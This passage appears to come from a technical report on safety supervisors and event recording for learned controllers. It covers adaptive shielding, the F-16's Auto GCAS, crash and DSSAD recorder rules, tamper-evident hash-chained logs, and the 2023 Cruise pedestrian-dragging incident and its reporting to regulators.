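Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, so the controller can do damage before it has learned anything. A shield is a supervisor that overrides any action it cannot show to be safe according to a model of the surroundings. It can work during training as well as afterwards.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a train that must stop before a given point. The shield lets the train accelerate only while the inequality derived above holds, with *d* as the remaining track, and otherwise makes it brake. A fixed shield must be designed for the weakest plausible brakes, so it is overcautious on most days. The adaptive version starts with cautious bounds on how the train responds to commands and tightens them as measurements come in.

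As an invented example, suppose the shield can at first assume only 0.5 m/s² of braking. At 20 m/s, the train needs 400 m to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed figure to 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 m, and the learned controller may keep its speed for another 150 m. Because the measurements contain random error, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with four case studies and report that it handles kinds of uncertainty that earlier methods could not. The method also complicates documentation, because the distance at which the shield acts depends on what the train has measured so far.

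In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let the neural network controlling a four-legged robot keep learning in the real world. They define a safe region for the robot's state and a smaller region inside it. When the state leaves the smaller region, a physics-based backup controller takes over and steers it back. The gap between the regions allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors. At each takeover, the backup updates its physical model from the latest sensor data, and the network later learns from the backup's recovery.

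The team trained the network in simulation at 0.6 m/s, then ran the real robot at 0.35 m/s. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the robot stayed safe with the backup switched off. With the backup on, it also withstood kicks, side pushes and a payload of about 4 lb dropped on its back.

Mao and colleagues also compared designs on a simulated course with rough ground, obstacles and ice. Real-DRL reached all four waypoints in 45.3 seconds. After two waypoints, a version of Neural Simplex collided and another supervised design fell. Mao and colleagues argue that such designs rely on a backup whose physical model may not fit unexpected conditions, much as a car's supervisor might be designed for a dry road. The comparison gives one outcome per design and comes from Real-DRL's own developers, so it is weak evidence about how often each would fail. Real-DRL's safety proof assumes a limit on the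 error in its physical model. The developers concede that the error may exceed this limit in conditions such as a snow squall, and they added a mechanism that estimates the error and compensates for it.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service for over a decade. Its main controller is a human pilot, not a network, but engineers face the same problem because nobody can write down everything a pilot might do. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

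Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began. According to Air Force Reserve Command, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

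The system's designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues' summary of the requirements, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying, or switch the system off.

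The designers also had to define interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. At the average descent rate in the 2016 incident, over 900 ft/s, an aircraft would lose about 1,400 ft in that time. The trigger therefore has both an earliest and a latest acceptable time to act, whereas the American standard for cars does not set both.

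Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests. Before the system entered general service, DefenceTalk reported a projection that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. By May 2020, it had saved 9 aircraft and 10 pilots, according to a Lockheed Martin statement carried by Defence Blog. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and counting a save requires a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time, though there is little doubt about this when the pilot was unconscious.

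That statement doesn't include the number of unwanted recoveries, so readers cannot calculate how many there were per aircraft saved. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98 per cent but do not separate missed recoveries from unwanted ones. Unwanted recoveries matter because one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. An official count of saves should therefore come with counts of unwanted activations and of flights with the system off.

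### What the documents have to cover

A supervisor has its own trigger, so it needs its own trigger specification. For the car in the braking example, the specification should give the switching formula, the values of *T*, *a* and *b*, and the sensors that supply *d* and *v*. It should cover the assumptions about the backup just as carefully, including the road surface, the state of the brakes, and whether the obstacle can move towards the car. Each assumption should have a test or a limit, such as a lower value of *b* when the wipers are on.

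Even a short written condition can be wrong. In one example, Hobbs and colleagues define a quantity that falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. They write that the backup acts near the edge, but their printed inequality activates it everywhere else. In *Real-DRL*, the printed condition requires the robot's state to lie exactly on the boundary of the smaller region. A robot that measures its state at intervals could cross that boundary between measurements and never meet the condition. The intended meaning is clear in both papers, but a programmer who copied the formulas would build a faulty supervisor. A reviewer can catch such mistakes by testing the formula on one safe state and one dangerous one.

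The specification should also predict how often takeovers will occur, and the operator should find out why each one happened. Suppose a fleet has 40 takeovers in a million kilometres, and simulation suggests that the learned controller would have stopped in time in 34 of them and crashed in the other six. The network needs more training on the kinds of danger it missed in those six. The switching condition seems too cautious in the other 34, and retraining the network may not reduce takeovers of that kind.

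A falling takeover rate can mean that the learned controller is improving. In a test of Real-DRL on a simple balancing task, the backup rarely acted after 50 episodes. But takeovers also become rarer when a dirty sensor hides obstacles from the supervisor, so the operator should regularly test the supervisor with known hazards. A network trained with a shield may also come to depend on it. If training does not penalise takeovers, the network can drive fast towards every obstacle and rely on the shield to brake.

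### Overcaution, shared sensors and harmful rescues

Critics of supervisors object that a rule designed for the worst possible controller will interrupt a good one. This is true of the supervisor described above, which assumes full acceleration. Suppose the learned controller holds 20 m/s until it is 52 m from an obstacle, then brakes steadily at 4 m/s². The car would stop 2 m short of the obstacle, but the supervisor takes over at 54.4 m. A supervisor that uses the proposed command instead would not interrupt this controller, because its takeover distance is 50 m at steady speed and about 42 m once the car is slowing at 4 m/s². This is safe only if the car is certain to carry out the command.

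Shared sensors are a more serious problem. Suppose a learned controller alone would cause six collisions per million kilometres, and its supervisor fails to prevent one in 100. If the failures are independent, 0.06 collisions per million kilometres remain. If half of the six come from a camera error that also misleads the supervisor, about three remain, or 50 times as many. The Air Force Research Laboratory notes that Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a terrain database. It also needs correct data on the aircraft's orientation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if a failed navigation unit left it without that data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

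Designers can have the supervisor check that its inputs are recent and plausible, and take no action if they are not. This avoids a wild manoeuvre but leaves no protection, so the driver or pilot must be told. A separate sensor that fails for different reasons gives better protection, provided it does not interfere with the first, as the two radars in Tempe might have.

The backup's action can also cause harm, as MCAS did despite its written trigger. A written trigger makes the action easier to predict and review but does not make it safe. The F-16's designers dealt with this by putting "do no harm" first and using one simple manoeuvre that pilots already knew.

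A supervisor also adds cost and more parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller alone can meet the requirements. On the simulated course in *Real-DRL*, the backup alone reached all four waypoints, taking 55.5 seconds instead of 45.3 with the learned controller. An operator in that position should first decide whether saving about ten seconds justifies using a learned controller.

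## What should be recorded when the controller acts, and when it does not?

A learned controller or its supervisor can act in a fraction of a second, and the operator may have to explain the action months later. In a car without a driver, the automated system may be "the only witness" of a collision, according to SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice for vehicle engineers. The record should let an engineer work out which condition triggered the action, which version of the controller was running, and what evidence the action was based on, none of which can be learned from an entry such as "brakes applied, 14:32".

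### A record of one activation

The fictional car from the earlier specification brakes when its collision score is at least 0.9 in three consecutive frames. The table, with invented values, shows what the car might record for one activation.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Brake command at 14:32:07.150; all clocks agree to within 1 ms |
| Inputs | Camera frames, radar readings and road speed (50 km/h at the command) |
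| Internal state | Two qualifying frames already counted; object 31 tracked for 1.2 s |
| Score and threshold | 0.9312 against 0.9 |
| Inhibiting conditions | Speed above 10 km/h; low range off; towing mode off; no sensor fault |
| Chosen action | Brake at 9 m/s² |
| Rejected actions | No action; warning only |
| Versions | Network 4.2, braking rule 1.7, threshold file 12, camera calibration 88 |
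| Actuator response | Deceleration of 9 m/s² reached after 0.41 s |
| Human input | Driver pressed the brake pedal at 14:32:07.230 |

The brakes took 0.41 seconds to reach full force, but the specification allows only 0.3. Without a record of the actuator's response, engineers might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the network.

The clocks matter because the driver pressed the pedal only 80 milliseconds after the controller acted. If the pedal sensor's clock had been 100 milliseconds behind, the record would show the driver braking first.

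The frame count explains why the car did not brake 50 milliseconds earlier, when the score may already have been above 0.9. Scores also need enough decimal places, because a log that rounds 0.8996 to 0.90 will make it look as if the score reached the threshold and the car failed to brake.

Recording rejected actions is most useful when a controller compares several options. For ACAS Xu, a log of all five advisory scores would show whether "strong left" won easily or barely beat "clear of conflict". An end-to-end driving policy may have no list of options, so the log should hold the command it proposed and the command its supervisor let through.

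ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard for logging in AI systems of all kinds. National standards bodies voted on it from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, in parallel with a European vote. According to its cover, the text may change and cannot be called an International Standard until it is published. An operator that designs a log around the draft should therefore check the design against the final edition. The operator will still need a field list for its own controller, because a standard for all AI systems is unlikely to list signals such as brake pressure.

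### Replay and what defeats it

In a replay, engineers run the same version of the controller on the recorded inputs and check whether it takes the same action. They load the archived network and settings, restore the controller's memory to its state at the start of the recording, feed in the inputs with their original timing, and compare the scores with the recorded ones frame by frame. If the scores match, the record contains what the controller needed to reach its decision. Engineers can then change one thing at a time, such as a shadow in the image, to find what caused the braking.

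A common reason for a replay to fail is that the recording omits the controller's memory. Autoware's braking module, for example, uses the median of recent estimates of an obstacle's speed. If the replay starts with an empty queue, the median will be different and the module may brake at a different moment. When the memory covers a fixed period, the recorder can start that much earlier. Some networks carry information forward indefinitely, so the recorder also has to save a snapshot of their memory.

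Video compression can also change the result of a replay, because it discards detail that people rarely notice but the network may respond to. If the score was 0.903 on the original image and is 0.897 on the compressed one, the car braked on the road but won't brake in the replay. The recorder can keep the original pixels for the few frames around the decision and compress the rest. It can also save the network's output for every frame, so that engineers can at least replay the written braking rule exactly.

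Some hardware gives slightly different results each time it runs the same calculation. Many processors keep only about seven significant digits, so the order of a sum can change the answer. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change whether the controller acts when a score is near the threshold. A team can measure them by replaying one recording 100 times. If the scores vary by up to 0.002 and the braking threshold is 0.9, a recorded score of 0.9312 should lead to braking every time, but a score of 0.9005 may not.

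Replay is also impossible if nobody kept the old version. The archive needs the weights, the threshold file, the camera calibration, and the software that prepared the images and ran the network. A retrained network with the same name cannot be used instead. Recording some activations on a test track and replaying them before release can reveal these problems when they are easiest to fix.

### What a crash recorder keeps

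Event data recorders in ordinary cars do not save most of this information. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), since amended, sets out what these recorders must save in cars and vans. Much as in the American rule described earlier, the recorder must save data when forward or sideways speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a restraint such as an airbag activates. The UN regulation adds another trigger, the activation of any system that protects people outside the car in a collision.

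The recorder has to save the status of automatic emergency braking twice a second for the five seconds before the event. The possible values are "actively warning", "actively engaged", "faulted", "off" and "not active". An investigator can see that the system braked, or that the driver had switched it off. The required data do not include the object the system detected, its score, the threshold or the software version. The regulation also does not cover the date, time or location.

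The timing is also imprecise. A value labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. A car at 20 m/s travels 22 m in that time, so the record may not show whether the controller braked early enough.

A collision with a pedestrian may not start a recording. Suppose a car of 1,800 kg hits a person of 75 kg at 40 km/h and carries them along. The impact slows the car by 40 × 75 / 1,875 = 1.6 km/h, and braking at 9 m/s² for 150 milliseconds slows it by another 4.9 km/h. The total of 6.5 km/h is below the threshold, even though the person may have been killed. The trigger for systems that protect people outside the car is meant for this kind of collision, but UNECE does not require carmakers to fit such systems.

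### The events that are missing

A recorder that saves only crashes loses most false activations and every missed activation that ends in a near miss. A recorder that saves only activations loses every missed activation. In an invented example, a fleet encounters 1,000 situations in a year that call for braking, and the controller brakes in 950 of them. Of the other 50, eight end in crashes and 42 end without a collision because a driver or pedestrian avoids it. The controller also brakes 200 times without cause, and none of its activations ends in a crash.

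| What starts a recording | Warranted activations saved | False activations saved | Missed activations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash | 0 of 950 | 0 of 200 | 8 of 50 |
| An activation | 950 of 950 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 50 |
| Either | 950 of 950 | 200 of 200 | 8 of 50 |

Even with both recording triggers, the files contain 958 situations that called for braking and eight misses. The team would conclude that the controller misses fewer than one in 100 dangers, when it misses one in 20. More driving would not correct this error, because the recorder would keep discarding the same kind of event. If the team also used the files for retraining, the retraining data would lack the 42 discarded near misses.

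### DSSAD, the recorder for automated driving

Regulators have designed a separate recorder for cars that drive themselves, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). UNECE's vehicle-rules forum adopted its regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that vehicles covered by the rules must have such a system. The regulation is number 185. Its recording provisions are in Annex 8, according to the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the regulators' working papers.

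DSSAD stores a timestamped list of events and a continuous recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists activation and deactivation of the driving feature, departures from the operational design domain, and fallback responses among the timestamped events. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, adds collisions, severe system failures and unexpected handovers to a person.

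The list of events takes little space, so it can cover a long period and show who or what was driving. The continuous recording covers only seconds but can help explain a particular action. For a fleet like Waymo's, the operator should also include in the list each request to remote staff and each answer. Otherwise, a car that waits 20 minutes at a dark traffic signal would leave a short recording of a stationary car and no explanation of the delay.

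Images became part of the continuous recording late in the process. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the draft that makes them mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the working party amended the recording specifications again before adoption, so designers should check the final regulation for the exact requirement.

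Seven seconds is a sensible length for the recording before an event. In the Tempe crash, a five-second recording would have missed the system's first two classifications of the pedestrian, at 5.6 and 5.2 seconds before impact. The seven seconds recorded afterwards can show whether the car stopped or drove on.

The working group also approved a definition of "detected objects" in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A list of detected objects would have been valuable in Tempe because it would have shown each change of label. An end-to-end policy may never produce such a list, so recording images and the controller's memory matters more for these systems. The European Commission submitted a paper on end-to-end systems in March 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

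### Storage for 14 seconds

Images can take up a lot of space even in the short window from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The table uses assumed values for a typical car, with 1 MB as a million bytes.

| Data | Assumptions | Size for 14 s |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical signals | 200 signals, 100 readings a second, 4 bytes each | 1.12 MB |
| Compressed video, one camera | 8 megabits a second | 14 MB |
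| Uncompressed images, one camera | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 20 frames a second | 1.74 GB |
| Uncompressed images, six cameras | The same for each camera | 10.5 GB |

The uncompressed images from one camera take up about 1,550 times as much space as the numerical signals. Compressing the images reduces this to about 12 times as much, but may prevent an exact replay.

Whether these sizes are a problem depends on how often a recording starts. The fictional car should brake once in 50,000 km, or about once every three years for a driver who covers 15,000 km a year. Even 10.5 GB per activation is manageable at that rate, but storage could become a problem if a recording trigger fires many times an hour.

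### Should a near miss start a recording?

Crash recorder data could reveal some missed activations if the recorder also saved near misses. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal, dated 5 November 2025, to trigger these recordings using time to collision, the measure that many braking systems already use. It also lists the Commission's 2 December proposal for a "Euclidean and predicted" version. OICA, which represents carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, had submitted a position paper on the idea in October.

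Calculating time to collision from Euclidean (straight-line) distance can make the recorder save events when no one is in danger. Suppose two cars approach each other in opposite lanes at 50 km/h each, a closing speed of 27.8 m/s. When they are 40 m apart, the straight-line time to collision is about 1.4 seconds. With an illustrative limit of 1.5 seconds, the recorder would save an event every time a car came the other way.

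One recording per oncoming car would produce 30,000 recordings a year, assuming 100 oncoming cars an hour and 300 hours of driving. They would take up 34 GB as numerical signals, 420 GB with compressed video from one camera, or 52 TB with uncompressed images. If the recorder had room for only three events, the minimum for a crash recorder under UN Regulation 160, and overwrote the oldest first, each recording would be lost in less than two minutes.

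Using predicted paths would remove most of these recordings, because the cars are not expected to meet. But the prediction may come from the system under investigation. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's lane, so a recorder that relied on its predictions would have detected no danger until then. If she had stepped back two seconds before the car arrived, it would not have recorded the near miss. A recorder can avoid this by calculating time to collision from a separate sensor and a simple assumption, such as constant speed and direction.

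TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification* lists several other measures, including the "deceleration rate to avoid the crash". For a stationary obstacle this is *v*² / (2*d*), by the stopping formula used earlier. A car 20 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s needs 2.5 m/s², which is comfortable braking. At 20 m/s it needs 10 m/s², which is about as hard as a car can brake. A recording trigger of 6 m/s² would therefore record only the second case. Unlike a fixed time to collision, this measure accounts for the extra time a fast car needs to stop.

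OICA and CLEPA state their general objection most clearly in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper on lorries and buses. They argue that a sudden deceleration, a vehicle's last stop and the activation of a safety system are unreliable signs of a crash. They also call sudden deceleration too sensitive for a recorder that must keep its data for several months. They would prefer to use a detected collision, together with either an optional restraint-system trigger or a new independent one.

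Hard braking is a poor sign of a crash, since most hard braking prevents one. But that is a reason to record it if the purpose is to find out how well the controller works. The dispute over recording it is therefore largely about what the recorder is for. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* reports that in an April 2026 debate about UN Regulation 160, the representative of AAPC, which speaks for American carmakers, said the event data recorder was not meant to be a research tool. But UNECE says the regulation's purposes are to investigate crashes and analyze how safety equipment performs, and it expects the data to help make designs safer.

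Industry also opposed a higher sampling rate because of the work involved. The regulators' working group chose 10 readings a second rather than two in March 2026, GlobalAutoRegs reports, but June notes in GlobalAutoRegs show that the two sides still disagreed about the rates. Storage alone is a weak objection. The 2021 regulation requires about 20 signals for the five seconds before a crash, or roughly 240 values at the lower rate and 1,100 at the higher one, and either would fit in a few kilobytes. Most of the work is more likely to come from connecting older electronic units to the recorder and testing the result.

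A better objection is that permanent memory wears out after a limited number of writes. A 2026 proposal for heavy vehicles has a sensible solution for one frequent recording trigger. The recorder would hold the data in temporary memory and copy it to permanent memory only if another trigger followed or someone turned off the vehicle's master switch. A car could treat near misses similarly, keeping the numerical signals for all of them but images only for the most serious.

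In July 2026, OICA and CLEPA themselves submitted proposals for UN Regulation 160 that include automatic emergency-braking events and a recorded time to collision of 0 to 5 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds. Recording these events would capture false activations that do not end in a crash. It would not capture missed activations, because time to collision would be saved after the controller had acted and would not itself trigger a recording.

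Regulators moved near misses to a second phase of work on DSSAD. According to the March 2026 notes in GlobalAutoRegs, the group still had to clarify the concept and what it would contribute to safety. Its October session was to consider second-phase documents. A manufacturer that wants evidence about missed activations will therefore need more than a recorder designed around collisions.

### What else should the operator save?

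The operator can start by recording suppressed activations, where the condition for acting was met but a mode, delay or supervisor prevented the action. If Uber had saved and reviewed each one-second suppression of braking, it could have seen how often the car needed that second to brake. Similarly, a log of the early disruption alarms that researchers ignored on the DIII-D tokamak would show whether any were real.

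Scores just below the braking threshold of 0.9 are also worth saving. Suppose a pedestrian gets a score of 0.88, the car does not brake, and the pedestrian steps back. That case is useful when the team next reviews the threshold. If the number of scores between 0.8 and 0.9 doubles after a software update, something has changed, even if the car brakes no more often than before. Cases where the score passed 0.9 for only two of the required three frames belong in the same file.

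Near-threshold recordings miss dangers that the network scores far below the threshold. If a person with an umbrella gets a score of 0.05, a recorder that uses the score can't distinguish the scene from an empty road. To find such cases, the operator needs a recording trigger that does not depend on the network. A good one is the driver braking hard or swerving sharply when the controller has done nothing. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), a technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes monitoring of this general kind, which runs alongside the driving system without interfering and is meant to get near misses recorded and investigated.

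The operator should also save a random sample of ordinary driving, because every other recording trigger selects unusual moments. If the recorder saves a window with probability *p*, each saved window represents 1/*p* windows of driving. The operator can then combine the different kinds of recording, as in this invented example.

| Score | Share of windows saved | Dangerous windows found | Estimated number on the road |
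|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | All | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Below 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 of 30,000 | 0, but possibly up to 3,000 |

By the rule of three, the rate in the last row could be as high as one in 10,000, or 3,000 of the 30 million windows the sample represents. The sample therefore cannot rule out that the controller misses most dangers. It is much more useful for measuring common things, such as how often the car drives at dusk or how the scores are distributed in normal traffic. The team needs both of these measurements to check its assumptions about the operational design domain and the threshold.

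Randomly saved images also show people who have nothing to do with any incident. An operator can reduce this problem by saving mostly numerical signals at random and keeping images for a much smaller sample. The operator should also log which recording trigger saved each window and with what probability, because the number of files can't later be converted into a rate without that information.

### Protecting the log from changes

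The operator that holds a log may also be the party it incriminates, so an outsider needs a way to detect changes. A hash function helps with this. It turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each code from the new record and the previous code:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub>)

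where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the record and H the hash function. Changing an old record changes its code and every code after it.

In a toy version, the recorder multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new record, and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the records 12, 40 and 9 give the codes 12, 24 and 77. If someone changes 40 to 41, the last two codes become 25 and 84, so the final code no longer matches the recorder's 77.

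The toy function is easy to defeat. A forger who also changes the last record from 9 to 2 gets 7 × 25 + 2 = 177, which gives the code 77 again. Cryptographers design real hash functions such as SHA-256 so that nobody can find such a substitute in practice.

Even a good hash function does not protect a chain that one party holds alone, because that party can change a record and recalculate every later code. Someone else has to keep a copy of the latest code. The car could send it once an hour to an insurer, a regulator or an independent archive, which would not need to see any images. If the operator later changed a record made before the last code was sent, the recalculated chain would not match the outside copy. The operator could still change newer records undetected, so the car should also send the code straight after any activation or collision.

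If each record contains the hash of an image instead of the image itself, the operator can delete old images for privacy or to save space without breaking the chain. Anyone who has a copy of an image can still check it against the hash.

A chain cannot show that a record was true when the car wrote it, because a faulty sensor or software designed to falsify data can put false data into a perfect chain. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the recorder never saved. If the recorder numbers its records and adds a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens, switching it off leaves a visible gap. For serious events, a second party should hold the recording itself as well as its hash, because a hash can prove that a file has changed but cannot restore it. A copy outside the car also survives a fire in the car. When the DSSAD working group met in February 2026, it had not settled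 whether to require fire-resistant storage.

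## What must be kept and reported, and what should an incident report say?

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco. Its operator, Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had recorded enough data to explain why, but its first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

### Why the Cruise car pulled over

Cruise (2024) filed reports from two outside investigations with California's utilities commission. The engineering firm Exponent analysed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators.

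A Nissan with a human driver hit the woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking 0.25 seconds before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 mph. It would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, when she had just landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

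The car stopped, then set off again with the woman underneath it and reached 7.7 mph. Setting off again was a separate action with its own trigger. After a collision, Cruise's software selected either an emergency stop (staying in place) or an "outermost lane stop" (moving out of traffic). The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been struck, which the software determined from tracking data recorded just before the impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the car's laser sensors could detect little more than one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact and selected the outermost lane stop.

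The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere to go. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position. In effect, the car moved because of this condition:

side impact recorded, and current position not acceptable

Both parts were wrong. The software was also no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the choice, because the software treated everything except vehicles the same way after a collision.

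The car made its final stop because one of its wheels was turning at a different rate from the others, and the mismatch put the car into a fault mode that required an immediate stop. It had not detected the person underneath. Someone who knew only that the car stopped after 20 feet might have wrongly concluded that it could detect a person there.

### What Cruise told the regulators

According to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on 3 October. NHTSA received the information in pieces.

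| Date in 2023 | What NHTSA received |
|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | A video call in which the recording stopped before the car moved again, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | The full 45-second video |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | First written report, without the dragging |
| 10 October | Second written report, with the same account and a statement that there were no updates |
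| 3 November | Third written report, with the dragging |

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, and the written reports were filed under it. The order asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyers who discussed the draft did not mention the dragging. Some employees believed that the description only had to cover the collision itself. A week later the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, was told only about the woman's medical condition, and filed the same text again.

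California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The DMV maintained that the video Cruise showed it at a meeting ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees there remembered playing the whole video, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which account was correct.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and a belief that the video needed no explanation. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and Stanford CIS pointed out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients. Later events also cast some doubt on the finding. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.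 Claims Journal (2024) reported that in November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). CarPro noted that the settlement also required a plan to improve crash reporting. Both the $1.5 million fine and the $500,000 fine were for the reports, not the collision.

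### What the missing trigger concealed

The first two reports described a hit-and-run driver who knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. An official who read only those reports would have had little reason to worry about the rest of the fleet. The third report added that the car had "attempted to pull over out of traffic, pulling the individual forward", but it still did not give the condition that triggered this action.

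Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, states that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore commanded the car to pull over. From this, an engineer knows to look for other collisions that the software would misclassify in the same way. Cruise identified one kind, in which a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path. All 950 units of the driverless system had the defect.

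Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was between 5 and 39 per cent. The actual collision therefore fits the higher rate better, although one event is weak evidence.

The recall report leaves out the mislabelled lane edge. This matters because the same map error could make a car leave a good stopping place after a real side impact, and the recall changed only the collision-detection software.

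### Six entries for an incident report

To explain an activation, an incident report needs six entries beyond the usual time, place and injuries. The table shows what those entries could have been for Cruise after the company finished its analysis.

| Entry | What it should contain | Cruise, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified condition | When the controller should have taken this action, from the trigger specification | Pull over after a collision unless the object struck, the place of impact or the severity calls for staying still |
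| Observed condition | What the controller's inputs and memory contained when it acted | Side impact recorded, although the woman was in front; lane edge mislabelled |
| Version | Software, weights, thresholds and maps in use | Blacked out in the public copy of Exponent's report |
| Replay result | Whether the same version repeats the action, and whether the corrected version does | Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car still |
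| Other units exposed | How many others have the same condition, and how often it could arise | 950 units; once in 10 million to 100 million miles |
| Interim measure | What the operator has done until a permanent correction is ready | Driverless fleet withdrawn on 26 October |

Comparing the specified condition with the observed one shows where to look for the fault. If the two conditions match and someone was still hurt, the specification is wrong. If they differ, the fault lies in the controller or its inputs. If the operator cannot fill in the specified condition, the specification has a gap.

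Nobody can complete all six entries in a day. Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations. The first report should therefore list every action the vehicle took, including those after the impact, and mark any condition that is still unknown. "The car stopped, then moved 20 feet; cause under investigation" would have been accurate on 3 October, and NHTSA would have known from it what to ask next.

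The replay entry needs results for both the original and the corrected software, because a good result from the corrected version proves little unless the original version repeats the action when replayed. Cruise's public statement gives only the result for the corrected software.

An operator need not know the cause of an incident before taking an interim measure. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars 24 days after the collision and two days after the DMV suspended its permit. On the first day, it could have set all its cars to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle until a person had checked the camera images. Some cars would have blocked a lane unnecessarily. An operator that considers such disruption too great should give its reasons in the report.

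### Borrowing the grid's categories

Incident reports are easier to compare if everyone sorts activations in the same way. Electricity companies in North America already do this under PRC-004, a NERC reliability standard for equipment that trips (opens) circuit breakers when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. The standard distinguishes failures to trip, slow trips and unnecessary trips, and all three categories also apply to learned controllers.

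| Grid category | Learned controller | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to trip | Missed activation | The situation was in the must-act region and the controller did nothing |
| Slow trip | Late activation | The situation was in the must-act region and the controller acted too late to meet the specification |
| Unnecessary trip | False activation | The situation was in the must-not-act region and the controller acted |

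Late activations should have their own category. Otherwise, one operator might count a late activation as a success because the brakes came on, while another counts it as a miss because the car hit someone, and their figures would not be comparable.

Three invented events involving the fictional car with pedestrian braking show how the sorting works.

In the first, the car is travelling at 50 km/h at night when an adult walks into its path. According to its specification, the car needs about 14.2 m to stop, including the three frames and the time for the brakes to build up. The log shows the score first reached 0.9 at 10 m. The car braked as designed from then on and hit the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. This is a late activation, and the log narrows the search for the cause because it shows that the brakes met their specification and the score did not rise soon enough.

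In the second event, the car brakes hard for a guardrail on a bend, and nobody is hurt. The specification lists guardrails in the must-not-act region, so this is a false activation.

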